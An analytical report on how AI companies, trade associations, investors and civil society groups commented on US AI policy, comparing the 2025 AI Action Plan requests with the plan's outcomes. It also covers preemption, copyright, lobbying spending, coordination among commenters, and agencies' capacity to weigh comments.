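In their filings, companies broadly favored American leadership and public support for infrastructure, and warned against 50 different sets of state rules. They disagreed about how much governance to accept. Microsoft and IBM wanted voluntary frameworks and good documentation, which they thought would make customers trust AI. Investors were the most hostile to regulation, and True Ventures called mandatory impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the main company to put safety first. Industry filings rarely mentioned discrimination, while civil rights groups wanted bias audits and a way for people to challenge decisions.

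The close reading is more reliable than the automated sorting. The researchers instructed the model to treat every trade association as civil society, along with individuals, governments and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. "Civil Society" therefore contains 9,318 of the 9,583 comments the study kept. If all 755 comments from organisations survived the filter, at most about 490 of those 9,318 came from organisations, so the "civil society" results mostly describe individuals upset about copyright. The group includes both the US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted Congress to override state laws, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which spoke up for state lawmakers. Nvidia isn't on the study's list of big companies, so any filing from it would have counted as "Small Tech".

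The International Center for Law & Economics, which the researchers grouped with universities and advocacy organisations, asked for federal guidelines that would preempt conflicting state rules. This complicates one of the paper's main conclusions, that industry wants federal preemption and civil society prefers local experiments.

The worldview labels have problems too. In a trial, Gemini and a second model agreed on about 85% of them, but two models can make the same mistake, and the paper does not report accuracy against labels assigned by people. Under the instructions, the model had to choose "National Security Hawk" whenever a comment emphasised American leadership in international competition. OSTP had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a company could receive the label just for repeating the language of the question.

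The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam". It kept 463 that expressed deep opposition to AI but offered no detailed proposals. By the Institute for Progress's standard, more than 8,000 individual comments lacked substance, so the Harvard filter seems to have removed a rather arbitrary few of them. The docket can't be a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", as the researchers call it, because the commenters chose to write.

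### What the organisations asked for

The Institute for Progress excluded submissions from individuals and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. The most popular topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Organisations made 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, 721 on security, 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks, 476 on government purchasing, 194 on export controls and 156 on open-source AI. Leading AI developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and the global market, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

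These figures measure how much organisations wrote about each topic, not how many supported a given policy. A group with 30 recommendations counts 30 times, and one recommendation can fall under several topics. The figures still help correct the impression given by company filings. For example, most export-control recommendations were for stronger or more effective controls, but someone who read only the chip makers' letters would have expected the opposite.

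IAPP compared the 755 organisations' comments with the finished plan and found that it included three widely shared requests: training for workers and students, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry, much of it through NIST. The plan left out three other common requests, on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The White House also added its own priorities, above all the campaign against "woke AI", which few commenters had stressed. IAPP doesn't report how many organisations supported each theme.

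### Eleven requests and what happened to them

The table compares specific company requests with the plan's text, taken from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The third column shows whether the administration had announced each aim before comments closed on 15 March.

| Request | Companies and investors that made it | Announced aim? | What the July plan did |
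|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up permits for data centres | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic | Yes | Adopted, with new exemptions from detailed environmental review |
| Expand the electricity supply | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon | Yes | General measures for the grid, with no numerical target |
| Buy more AI for government, faster | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | In part | Adopted, with a political neutrality condition for language models |
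| Enforce chip export controls better | Anthropic | In general terms | Location checks on chips and more monitoring abroad |
| Keep export controls off open-weight models | Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Cloudflare | Existing policy | Encouraged open models and proposed no controls on them |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Anthropic | No | Not adopted |
| Test powerful models for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Adopted, in partnership with developers |
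| Create a centre for sharing AI threat information | True Ventures | No | Adopted under the same name |
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz | No | Told agencies to consider states' AI rules when awarding funds |
| Protect training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Meta, Google | No | No mention of copyright |
| Limit developers' liability for misuse | Google, True Ventures, OpenAI | No | No general protection, but a review of past consumer protection cases |

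Companies did best where they and the president already agreed. OpenAI suggested "categorical exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act, which let agencies skip detailed review for whole classes of project, and the White House recommended new ones for data centres. But the Institute for Progress found the same request in many submissions, and Trump had ordered faster permitting for energy projects on his first day back in office. OpenAI also wanted more training for electricians and heating and cooling technicians. The plan includes both trades, but almost any plan to build data centres would.

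When a company attached a number to a popular aim, the plan usually left the number out. Anthropic (2025) wanted a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, estimating that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts by then. The White House promised to strengthen the grid and connect new power sources quickly, but set no measurable target.

### The requests that may have made a difference

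Of the companies' requests, federal testing of AI models is the most likely to have changed the plan. In early 2025 the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested advanced models, looked likely to close. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In March *America crafts an AI action plan*, a review of the filings in the technology newsletter Platformer, described the institute as being gutted. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve it and to have NIST develop national security evaluations with leading developers. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it and wanted the government to check foreign models for back doors and malign influence.

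The Commerce Department kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June. In the plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also told CAISI, in wording close to OpenAI's, to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The Commerce Department had used almost the same phrase in its June announcement, so the wording entered government language between the close of comments and the plan's release.

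That sequence is consistent with company influence, and the request was specific and went against the political mood. But the companies were not the only ones asking. The Institute for Progress found many recommendations to fund a government hub for testing models, and the Center for Data Innovation also wanted to keep the institute. Officials may also have decided on their own that they needed testers after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, in January 2025.

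The plan also adopted only part of what each company proposed. OpenAI had proposed that companies that volunteered for testing get protection from liability and from state laws on the security of advanced models. The plan included the voluntary testing but not the protection. Anthropic had argued that developers should be required to test their systems if evidence of critical national security risks emerged, but the plan did not include that requirement.

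True Ventures had a smaller success that is easier to trace. The investment firm proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, and the White House recommended one under the Department of Homeland Security. The names match exactly, but banks, power companies and other industries have had Information Sharing and Analysis Centers for decades, so the name was an obvious choice. Anthropic had also proposed channels modelled on those centres for sharing intelligence between AI labs and the government.

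Anthropic wanted officials to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. The White House told agencies to give language models to all employees whose work could benefit. Meta wanted agencies to use open models, and in September 2025 the government's central purchasing agency, the GSA, made Meta's Llama models available to every department (GSA, 2025). The GSA had already made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August, so the openness of Llama probably wasn't the deciding factor.

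Anthropic's success on purchasing didn't last. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September.

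### Where the companies contradicted one another

Several companies cited DeepSeek in support of different policies. OpenAI said that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, the race was "effectively over", so the government should defend fair use. Meta said that controls on open models would leave the world to build on Chinese ones. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even openly malicious ones, and concluded that the government needed to test such models quickly. Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta had been lobbying for these policies before DeepSeek became well known.

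The sharpest disagreement was over model weights. Meta defended open models, as it had in the 2024 docket, and wanted Washington to promote American ones abroad. Platformer noted that Meta's filing did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights" and warned that the theft of one advanced model could badly damage the whole export control system. IBM wanted controls to focus on hardware instead of weights, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*. OpenAI called open versus closed "a false choice" and said any controls on weights should also help American models spread.

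Carvão and colleagues group Amazon with Anthropic as companies that saw openness as a security risk. The Amazon passage they quote doesn't support this, because it is about using AI to improve cyber defence and doesn't mention open models.

Meta got most of what it wanted. The White House called open models valuable for start-ups, researchers and American influence, and let each developer decide whether to publish its weights. IBM's chief executive praised the emphasis on open innovation, and Meta welcomed the support for investment, according to Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*. More than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

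The companies also disagreed about chips. Anthropic asked for the tighter limits it later sought in the diffusion docket and an end to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's tiers but move many more countries into the top one and abolish the national caps. Google worried about the burden on American cloud companies, according to Just Security, a law and policy forum that compared the submissions. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, dropped the diffusion rule in May, and said in July, days before the plan came out, that it would allow H20 sales again.

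The plan calls for both more foreign sales and tighter enforcement. It proposes that groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of American chips, models and software. In an October notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Commerce Department asked how to run that programme, and by April 2026 it had opened its first call for proposals.

Companies did agree on giving safety little emphasis. The word "safety" appears only three times in OpenAI's submission, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in reference to foreign standards and regulators. Platformer had reported only one use. Anthropic presented its usual concerns about dangerous models as questions of national security. Filings written for a new administration show which arguments a company thinks will work, but can be a poor guide to what it believes.

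### The second request: which rules should go?

One of the plan's first recommendations was another request for information, which OSTP issued in September 2025 to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. That request drew hundreds of comments, compared with more than 10,000 for the plan, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape*.

OSTP had asked about federal rules, but the Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute (a free-market think tank) and the Consumer Technology Association all asked in their replies for preemption of state rules. They also wanted faster permits and greater reliance on existing standards. OpenAI (2025) praised the plan in its October filing, then discussed energy supply.

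NetChoice, a trade association, asked the administration to withdraw the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made under President Biden, calling their language vague and subjective. Its members include Google, Meta and Amazon, which had all signed the commitments.

OSTP had suggested that some regulations were mismatched with AI because they assumed human supervision. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, feared that officials would put civil rights laws in this category, and asked for independent audits of high-risk systems. Axios expected deregulation and a federal standard to prevail regardless of the comments, because the administration had already made its views clear.

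### Preemption after the plan

Industry's most widely shared new request, overriding state laws, was one that OSTP could not grant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress, and TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* noted that an executive order would not be enough. The companies were in effect asking the White House to press Congress.

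In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and the president signed the budget without it. The AI Action Plan came out less than three weeks after he signed it.

The White House then tried to use federal money to pressure states. It told agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's AI rules and limit awards if those rules might make the funding less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) noted that the plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. IAPP lists the funding condition among the administration's own ideas, which is fair for the method, but companies had asked for what it was meant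 to achieve.

In December 2025, after supporters failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI. In April, White House officials reportedly called Republican legislators in Missouri and Tennessee to urge them to weaken their AI bills.

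The companies won over the president on preemption but not enough senators, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Members had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to the news site Transformer (2026).

### Copyright after the plan

On copyright, the White House did not openly side with either the companies or the thousands of individuals who wrote in. Meta had asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted works is fair use. OpenAI asked more broadly for the government to shape international policy, monitor copyright lawsuits and intervene where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission opposing any weakening of copyright, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers,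 wanted licensing agreements.

Some of the companies' arguments reached OSTP through lesser-known organizations. AI Progress (2025), a non-profit coalition, stressed the "essential role" of existing copyright law in innovation. The docket lists its comment under Avoq, a Washington public affairs firm.

The plan doesn't mention copyright, though Trump said in his speech on the day of its release that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The omission did little harm to AI companies, since most already believed that training on copyrighted work was lawful, and it let the administration avoid a fight with the film and music industries. Despite their numbers, creators got nothing they had asked for except the absence of an order against them.

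In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House said it believed training on copyrighted works was lawful, but that the courts should settle the question. Most companies had asked the Copyright Office for that in 2023. The recommendations fell well short of what Meta wanted in 2025 and left publishers and authors free to continue their lawsuits.

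## Do AI companies speak with one voice?

AI companies have often asked governments for the same things, such as freedom to train on copyrighted works, voluntary standards and a single national set of rules. An official may mistake ten comments written by one lobbyist for ten independent judgements, which would deserve much more weight. But companies can also make the same request without coordinating, because they are in the same business and would bear the same costs.

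American antitrust law generally leaves competitors free to petition the government jointly, and trade associations exist to do so. Coordinated comments mislead an agency only when officials can't see that they are connected.

### How to tell coordination from shared interest

Reused wording is usually the best evidence of coordination. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of corporate donations and public comments, describes a 2014 case in which the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments that matched, word for word, the lobbying materials of a power company that was giving it money. In an Ohio case, several non-profits gave written testimony in favour of bailing out a bankrupt utility that had funded them, and file metadata showed that the utility's lobbyist had created all the documents.

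A shared phrase is much weaker evidence than a shared paragraph, because both authors may have taken it from a statute, a court ruling or the agency's own question. A shared mistake is stronger evidence, since two people are unlikely to make the same one independently.

Companies that belong to the same trade associations have a chance to agree on a position, but shared membership doesn't show that they did. A joint letter is coordination, but officials can see who signed it. Funding is harder to spot, because non-profits often don't name their donors in their comments. It helps to ask whether a comment's subject fits the group's normal work. When AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to the Federal Communications Commission in support. AT&T's foundation had given the shelter money five months before the companies announced the merger.

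### Do donations buy comments?

Bertrand and colleagues looked for such links across the federal government. They started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, and used tax records to find grants from the companies' charitable foundations. They then collected comments from Regulations.gov for 2003 to 2016, with about 16,000 from 892 of the companies and 52,000 from 11,000 non-profits that had received at least one foundation grant.

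Most companies and non-profits have no subject in common, so in a given year only 0.175% of possible pairs commented on the same rule. A pair was 76% more likely to do so if the company's foundation had given to the non-profit that year or the year before. This figure comes from comparing each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting common interest can't explain it. With the strictest controls, the increase was 46%. Donations made the year after the comments showed no such link.

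The pair's comments also resembled each other slightly more after a donation. The researchers used software to compare the mix of words in the two texts. Similarity rose by about 5% of a standard deviation, or 6% when they compared each pair with itself, though the 6% estimate could plausibly be due to chance. They also checked the comments' tone and found no sign that non-profits were using a company's vocabulary to argue against it.

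Agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. When explaining the final rule, they used language about 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment and named the company 33% more often. The 33% figure covers only agencies that habitually name commenters, and the effect was much smaller when other agencies were included. Allowing for what each company spent on lobbying the agency made almost no difference.

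The study doesn't establish that donations changed any rule, because an agency's explanation isn't the binding text. It also doesn't prove that non-profits sold their opinions. The researchers suggest that companies may instead fund groups that already agree with them, just as a relevant rule comes up. They doubt that companies could target their giving so precisely, but note that even this could mislead an agency, because the group might not have commented without the grant.

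Companies gave about $250 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what the researchers estimate the companies spent on lobbying the same agencies. Not all of this giving was necessarily political. A companion paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

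The method would be hard to apply to AI. It misses money that companies or their executives give directly rather than through a foundation. The data end in 2016, when OpenAI was a year old and Anthropic did not exist. Most of the main AI dockets have no final rule in which an agency explains how it treated the comments. The researchers also found weak signs that donations had less effect on research and policy groups than on other non-profits, and think tanks wrote many of the non-profit comments on AI.

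### Trade associations and their members

A large AI company can reach the same officials through several associations. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to CCIA, NetChoice and the Frontier Model Forum, which also includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI have been members of BSA, which represents makers of business software. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents software firms and publishers of business information. Anyone who counts comments may therefore count Google four times.

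The associations also work together, sometimes openly. CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*, from October 2026, identifies SIIA as the organiser in its title.

The associations share members but make different requests. In the 2026 docket on AI agents, the Frontier Model Forum asked for research and guidance, while CCIA also argued against new laws without a proven gap. NetChoice asked the White House to withdraw safety commitments that its own members had signed. Google, Meta and Amazon could hardly have made that request under their own names without embarrassment, which is one reason for companies to pay an association to lobby for them.

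An association can also hide disagreement among its members. The Forum's members include Anthropic, which wants a federal agency to be able to block dangerous models, and Meta, which opposes review before release. The Forum's three-page letter may contain few policy proposals partly because its members agree on little.

The Chamber of Progress describes itself as a "center-left tech industry policy coalition", and its corporate partners have included Amazon and Google. In *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023), a summary of its filing to the Copyright Office, it added that its partners have no vote on or veto over its positions. Even if that is true, a partner can still influence those positions because it can stop paying if it dislikes them.

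The Chamber's 2023 filing makes a useful side-by-side comparison with Anthropic's, which reached the same docket that autumn.

| Question | Chamber of Progress | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Is copying works for training lawful? | "Intermediate copying has always been fair use" | The copying is "merely an intermediate step" |
| Does training harm the market? | Training sets don't disrupt the market for current derivative works | The legal test is whether a product substitutes for the original, not whether it competes |
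| Is a new law needed? | No | Current law can deal with chatbots that reproduce protected works |
| What about artists and owners? | No law should bring artistic style within copyright | Willing to discuss "appropriate permission regimes" |

The two filings share a line of argument and the unusual term "intermediate copying." Courts have used that term since the 1990s, including in the video game cases Anthropic relied on, so any copyright lawyer on the companies' side would know it. But Anthropic's filing was more conciliatory about what to offer artists. The similarities probably come from shared case law, or at most from shared legal advice. Google, one of the Chamber's partners, also opposed early legislation, but so did copyright owners.

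One pair of filings can't rule out copying elsewhere in a docket, and the associations' heavier use of legal sources doesn't settle the question either. Researchers could check for this by running text-matching software like the kind Bertrand and colleagues used on every AI comment, but the main studies of AI dockets measured citations, sentiment and worldviews.

### Groups that companies fund

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has filed comments in Washington and London. Google, Microsoft and Meta all support it, according to *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), an article on the website of the Center's parent organisation, ITIF.

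The Center's funders had different interests in the 2024 docket on open-weight models. The Center asked NTIA to be "agnostic" about whether it placed requirements on open or closed developers, though it acknowledged that open models could help with accountability. None of the funders had much reason to object to this position. But the R Street Institute asked for the same neutrality, and a researcher who believed in regulating uses instead of technologies would have done so too.

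Bertrand and colleagues could compare what non-profits wrote before and after a grant. That comparison isn't possible for the Center, because its three supporters were already funding it when NTIA opened the docket. An official can only look up the funders and treat the Center's agreement with them as weaker support than agreement from a group without such ties.

### Do creators and advocates coordinate too?

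Creators' organisations coordinate at least as much as AI companies, and more visibly. Thousands of replies to the British copyright consultation followed campaigners' templates, and hundreds of Hollywood figures signed one submission to the White House. The Association of American Publishers belongs to the Copyright Alliance, and both filed in the 2023 copyright docket, so publishers also appeared more than once.

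Advocacy groups often sign letters together, as Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology did on open models and EPIC did with two consumer and children's groups in Colorado. Some also share funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker concerned about risks from advanced AI, has funded both Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and CNAS. Both commented on AI agents in 2026 and wanted NIST to do more. An official who discounts the Center for Data Innovation because of its funders should also consider who funds these two groups.

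Creators aren't unanimous either, as Authors Alliance's disagreement with the publishers over fair use showed.

These examples suggest that coordination is common on every side and easiest to see when it is least deceptive, as in open letters that list their signers. The funding of apparently independent groups deserves more attention, but there is little public evidence about it in AI.

Companies' own filings are better evidence of independence. Fortune (2025) compared the Action Plan submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google and found that they "don't all want the same things". The firms opposed one another on open weights and chip exports, which somewhat weakened their common front and suggests that they were not coordinating their positions.

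### What OpenAI told Brussels in private

A company can also tell different audiences contradictory things. The clearest documented case involves the European Union's AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper, which *TIME* later obtained through freedom of information requests (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified its products as high-risk if their output could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and described its own safeguards as industry-leading. Microsoft and Google had likewise argued that the heaviest duties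 should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Parliament instead gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But three large companies had asked for much the same thing, so the outcome can't show which of them, if any, persuaded anyone.

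Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured world capitals calling for regulation. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, saw a contradiction in OpenAI asking politicians to regulate it and boasting of its safeguards while refusing to let those safeguards become a legal minimum.

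OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for the paper, that the law had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goals. This defence has some merit. The paper predates ChatGPT, and a company can consistently support licensing unusually powerful future models while seeking to exempt GPT-3 from rules designed for medical devices and hiring software. Still, it is convenient for a company to want strict rules for products it hasn't built and light ones for products it is selling.

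### What the money adds

Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, but they do show that AI developers are quickly becoming ordinary large lobbyists.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million.

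Older companies still spend more on lobbying. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the previous six months. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) put the first-quarter total for 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

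Some AI companies favour more oversight, POGO notes, and campaign money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, nevertheless told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In July 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described political committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. The best known, Leading the Future, took money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as an individual, which isn't quite the same as company support. Meta put "tens of millions" of dollars into its own committee against AI regulation, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

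Anthropic's and Meta's campaign money matches their public positions. OpenAI's position is less clear, because by autumn 2026 the company was describing state AI laws as useful while its president's donations had helped fund a campaign against them.

### How five companies say they want to be governed

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers in November 2026. The table gives its findings on the most contested subject, pre-release checks on powerful models.

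| Company | Who would check models? | Could anyone block a release? | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | An expanded CAISI | Not addressed | Independent audits, which every state law should require |
| Google | A new body that industry funds and government supervises | No general power; developers certify their own models | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
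| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, by refusing a licence | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | Government, with access to partly trained models and company staff | No; Meta rejects review before release | External audits not mentioned |

The five companies disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop them, with Anthropic and Meta furthest apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", while Meta warned that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead.

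Microsoft's row is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a paper written three years earlier, when several companies were calling for licences. The comparison also covers only what companies chose to publish, so omissions are hard to interpret. Meta may oppose outside audits, or may not have discussed them because its essay was on another theme.

Chief executives sometimes go further than their companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had converged on outside testing of the most advanced models. Amodei compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, similar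 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries.

These are broadly the same ideas as in the November table, but the companies' versions are softer. Google would have developers certify themselves, and OpenAI left open whether the government's testers could halt a release. Altman's essay implies more coercion than OpenAI's agenda does, because his forum would use access to advanced models and markets to enforce its standards. OpenAI's lobbyists are more likely to defend the agenda, so it is the better guide for an official drafting a rule.

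Axios also reported a concern that rules all three leaders welcome could protect them from competition, because large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process and start-ups do not. The three could have reached that position without coordinating. Meta opposed review even though it has just as many lawyers, so the ability to absorb compliance costs can't fully explain the leaders' position.

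### OpenAI on licensing and testing, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has written enough on mandatory oversight to show how one company's position changed.

| Date | Audience | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | NTIA docket on AI accountability | Supported registration and licensing of future, highly capable models |
| March 2024 | NTIA docket on open weights | Stressed competition and "many different paths" to beneficial AI |
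| March 2025 | White House docket on the AI Action Plan | Testing to be voluntary, with relief from state laws in return |
| By November 2026 | Public policy agenda and an essay on state laws | Independent audits in every state law; a larger testing role for CAISI |

In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI suggested that developers might need a licence to create models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security, as airlines and drug makers do. OpenAI also proposed licences for companies that supply computing power, to help enforce the rules. It was more cautious about outside assessors, saying only that their work "may be increasingly valuable".

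That put it well ahead of general business opinion. In the same docket, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) recommended risk-based rules and filling gaps in existing law.

By March 2025 the emphasis had reversed. OpenAI called proposed state laws "overly burdensome" and said companies should work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*.

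In 2026 OpenAI moved part of the way back to its earlier position, though it did not return to supporting licensing. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it wanted every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. It now described state laws as a bridge to a national standard, under the label "reverse federalism".

Changed circumstances explain much of this. In 2023, the administration was considering how to hold AI developers accountable, and NTIA had asked about that. By 2025, a new administration wanted fewer burdens on companies. By late 2026, it was dealing with that summer's hacking incidents and had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company facing improvised restrictions has good reason to prefer predictable audits. OpenAI had also learned more about its own technology, and a company's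 views on testing should change as it does more testing.

The strategic explanation fits the same dates. In each period OpenAI asked for something the government was likely to welcome. It was also more enthusiastic about distant rules than imminent ones. Licensing in 2023 was an idea for future models, whereas the EU's high-risk category and the state bills of 2025 threatened products it already sold. Its 2026 position is the exception, because states can pass audit requirements quickly and OpenAI would have to comply with them.

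A company's docket submissions would look similar whether it was adapting honestly to events or following the political mood. The difference would show in how the company responded when a government proposed a binding rule it had earlier requested. Anthropic passed a version of this test when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, although the law largely required practices that it and other leading developers had already adopted. It has since moved from asking for federal testing, mandatory only if serious risks emerged, to asking for an agency that could block releases.

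Meta's position has changed least. It defended open models in 2024 and 2025, paid for campaigns against AI regulation, and rejected review before release in 2026. Its earlier filings have therefore predicted its later ones better than OpenAI's have, although both companies' positions have suited their businesses equally well.

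## Can agencies weigh the comments they receive?

Officials can notice that a company has changed its position, or that four trade associations in a docket share a member, only if they have time to read the filings closely. The offices that run AI dockets also register copyrights, license exports and test models, which leaves less time for reading.

### What reading a docket involves

Staff usually begin by removing duplicates, because a mass comment campaign may lead thousands of people to file the same letter. Software can do this by breaking each comment into short overlapping runs of words, condensing them into a small set of numbers, and grouping comments whose numbers mostly match. Spangher and colleagues used a version of this method called MinHash and kept one comment from each group. This leaves far fewer comments to read, but if a nurse adds a paragraph about her own hospital to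 a campaign's template, her comment could be grouped with the others and dropped, and that paragraph would be lost.

Staff then sort the remaining comments by subject. This is easier for a draft rule, where they can file each comment under a numbered provision, than for a request for information. Staff can also easily misplace a comment. In the DOCKET data, the typical provision that received any comments received only two, so one misfiled comment could be half of what the agency heard about that provision.

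Agencies then summarise the comments and, in a rulemaking, answer them. Their lawyers have to find the objections that could lead a court to strike down the rule, which may be a handful among millions. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules. A researcher could recover only about 1,200 links between a comment and a reply from the comments the Commission cited.

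Officials who read only organisations' comments would save time but miss some expertise. A language model classed about 30% of the DOCKET comments as technical, meaning they did things like cite statutes or address particular provisions. It classed nearly 10% of individuals' comments as technical.

### Four agencies and their workloads

The Copyright Office has about 450 full-time employees, as its head, Perlmutter (2026), told a Senate subcommittee in May. It had nearly 600 in the late 1970s. Its staff register works, run a small-claims tribunal and oversee music licensing, and only some of them work on policy. The Office still reviewed more than 10,000 AI comments and wrote a reasoned report that cites them. The report includes findings on AI training, recommends a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, and concludes that writing prompts is unlikely on its own to make someone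 an author. The last part of the report came out about 20 months after the Office first asked for comments.

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, had $11 million for 2026, and the administration asked Congress for $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). CAISI's docket on AI agents received more than 80 substantive comments, and the centre published a summary of them about two months after the comment period closed. It has since opened another docket, for a draft on how to measure the help AI gives people with difficult tasks, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

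BIS, which runs export controls, has grown, but mostly for purposes other than weighing comments. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS used most of the recent money to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for technology supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counts 218 employees in the division that reviews export licence applications and more than 30,000 applications a year, or about 140 per employee.

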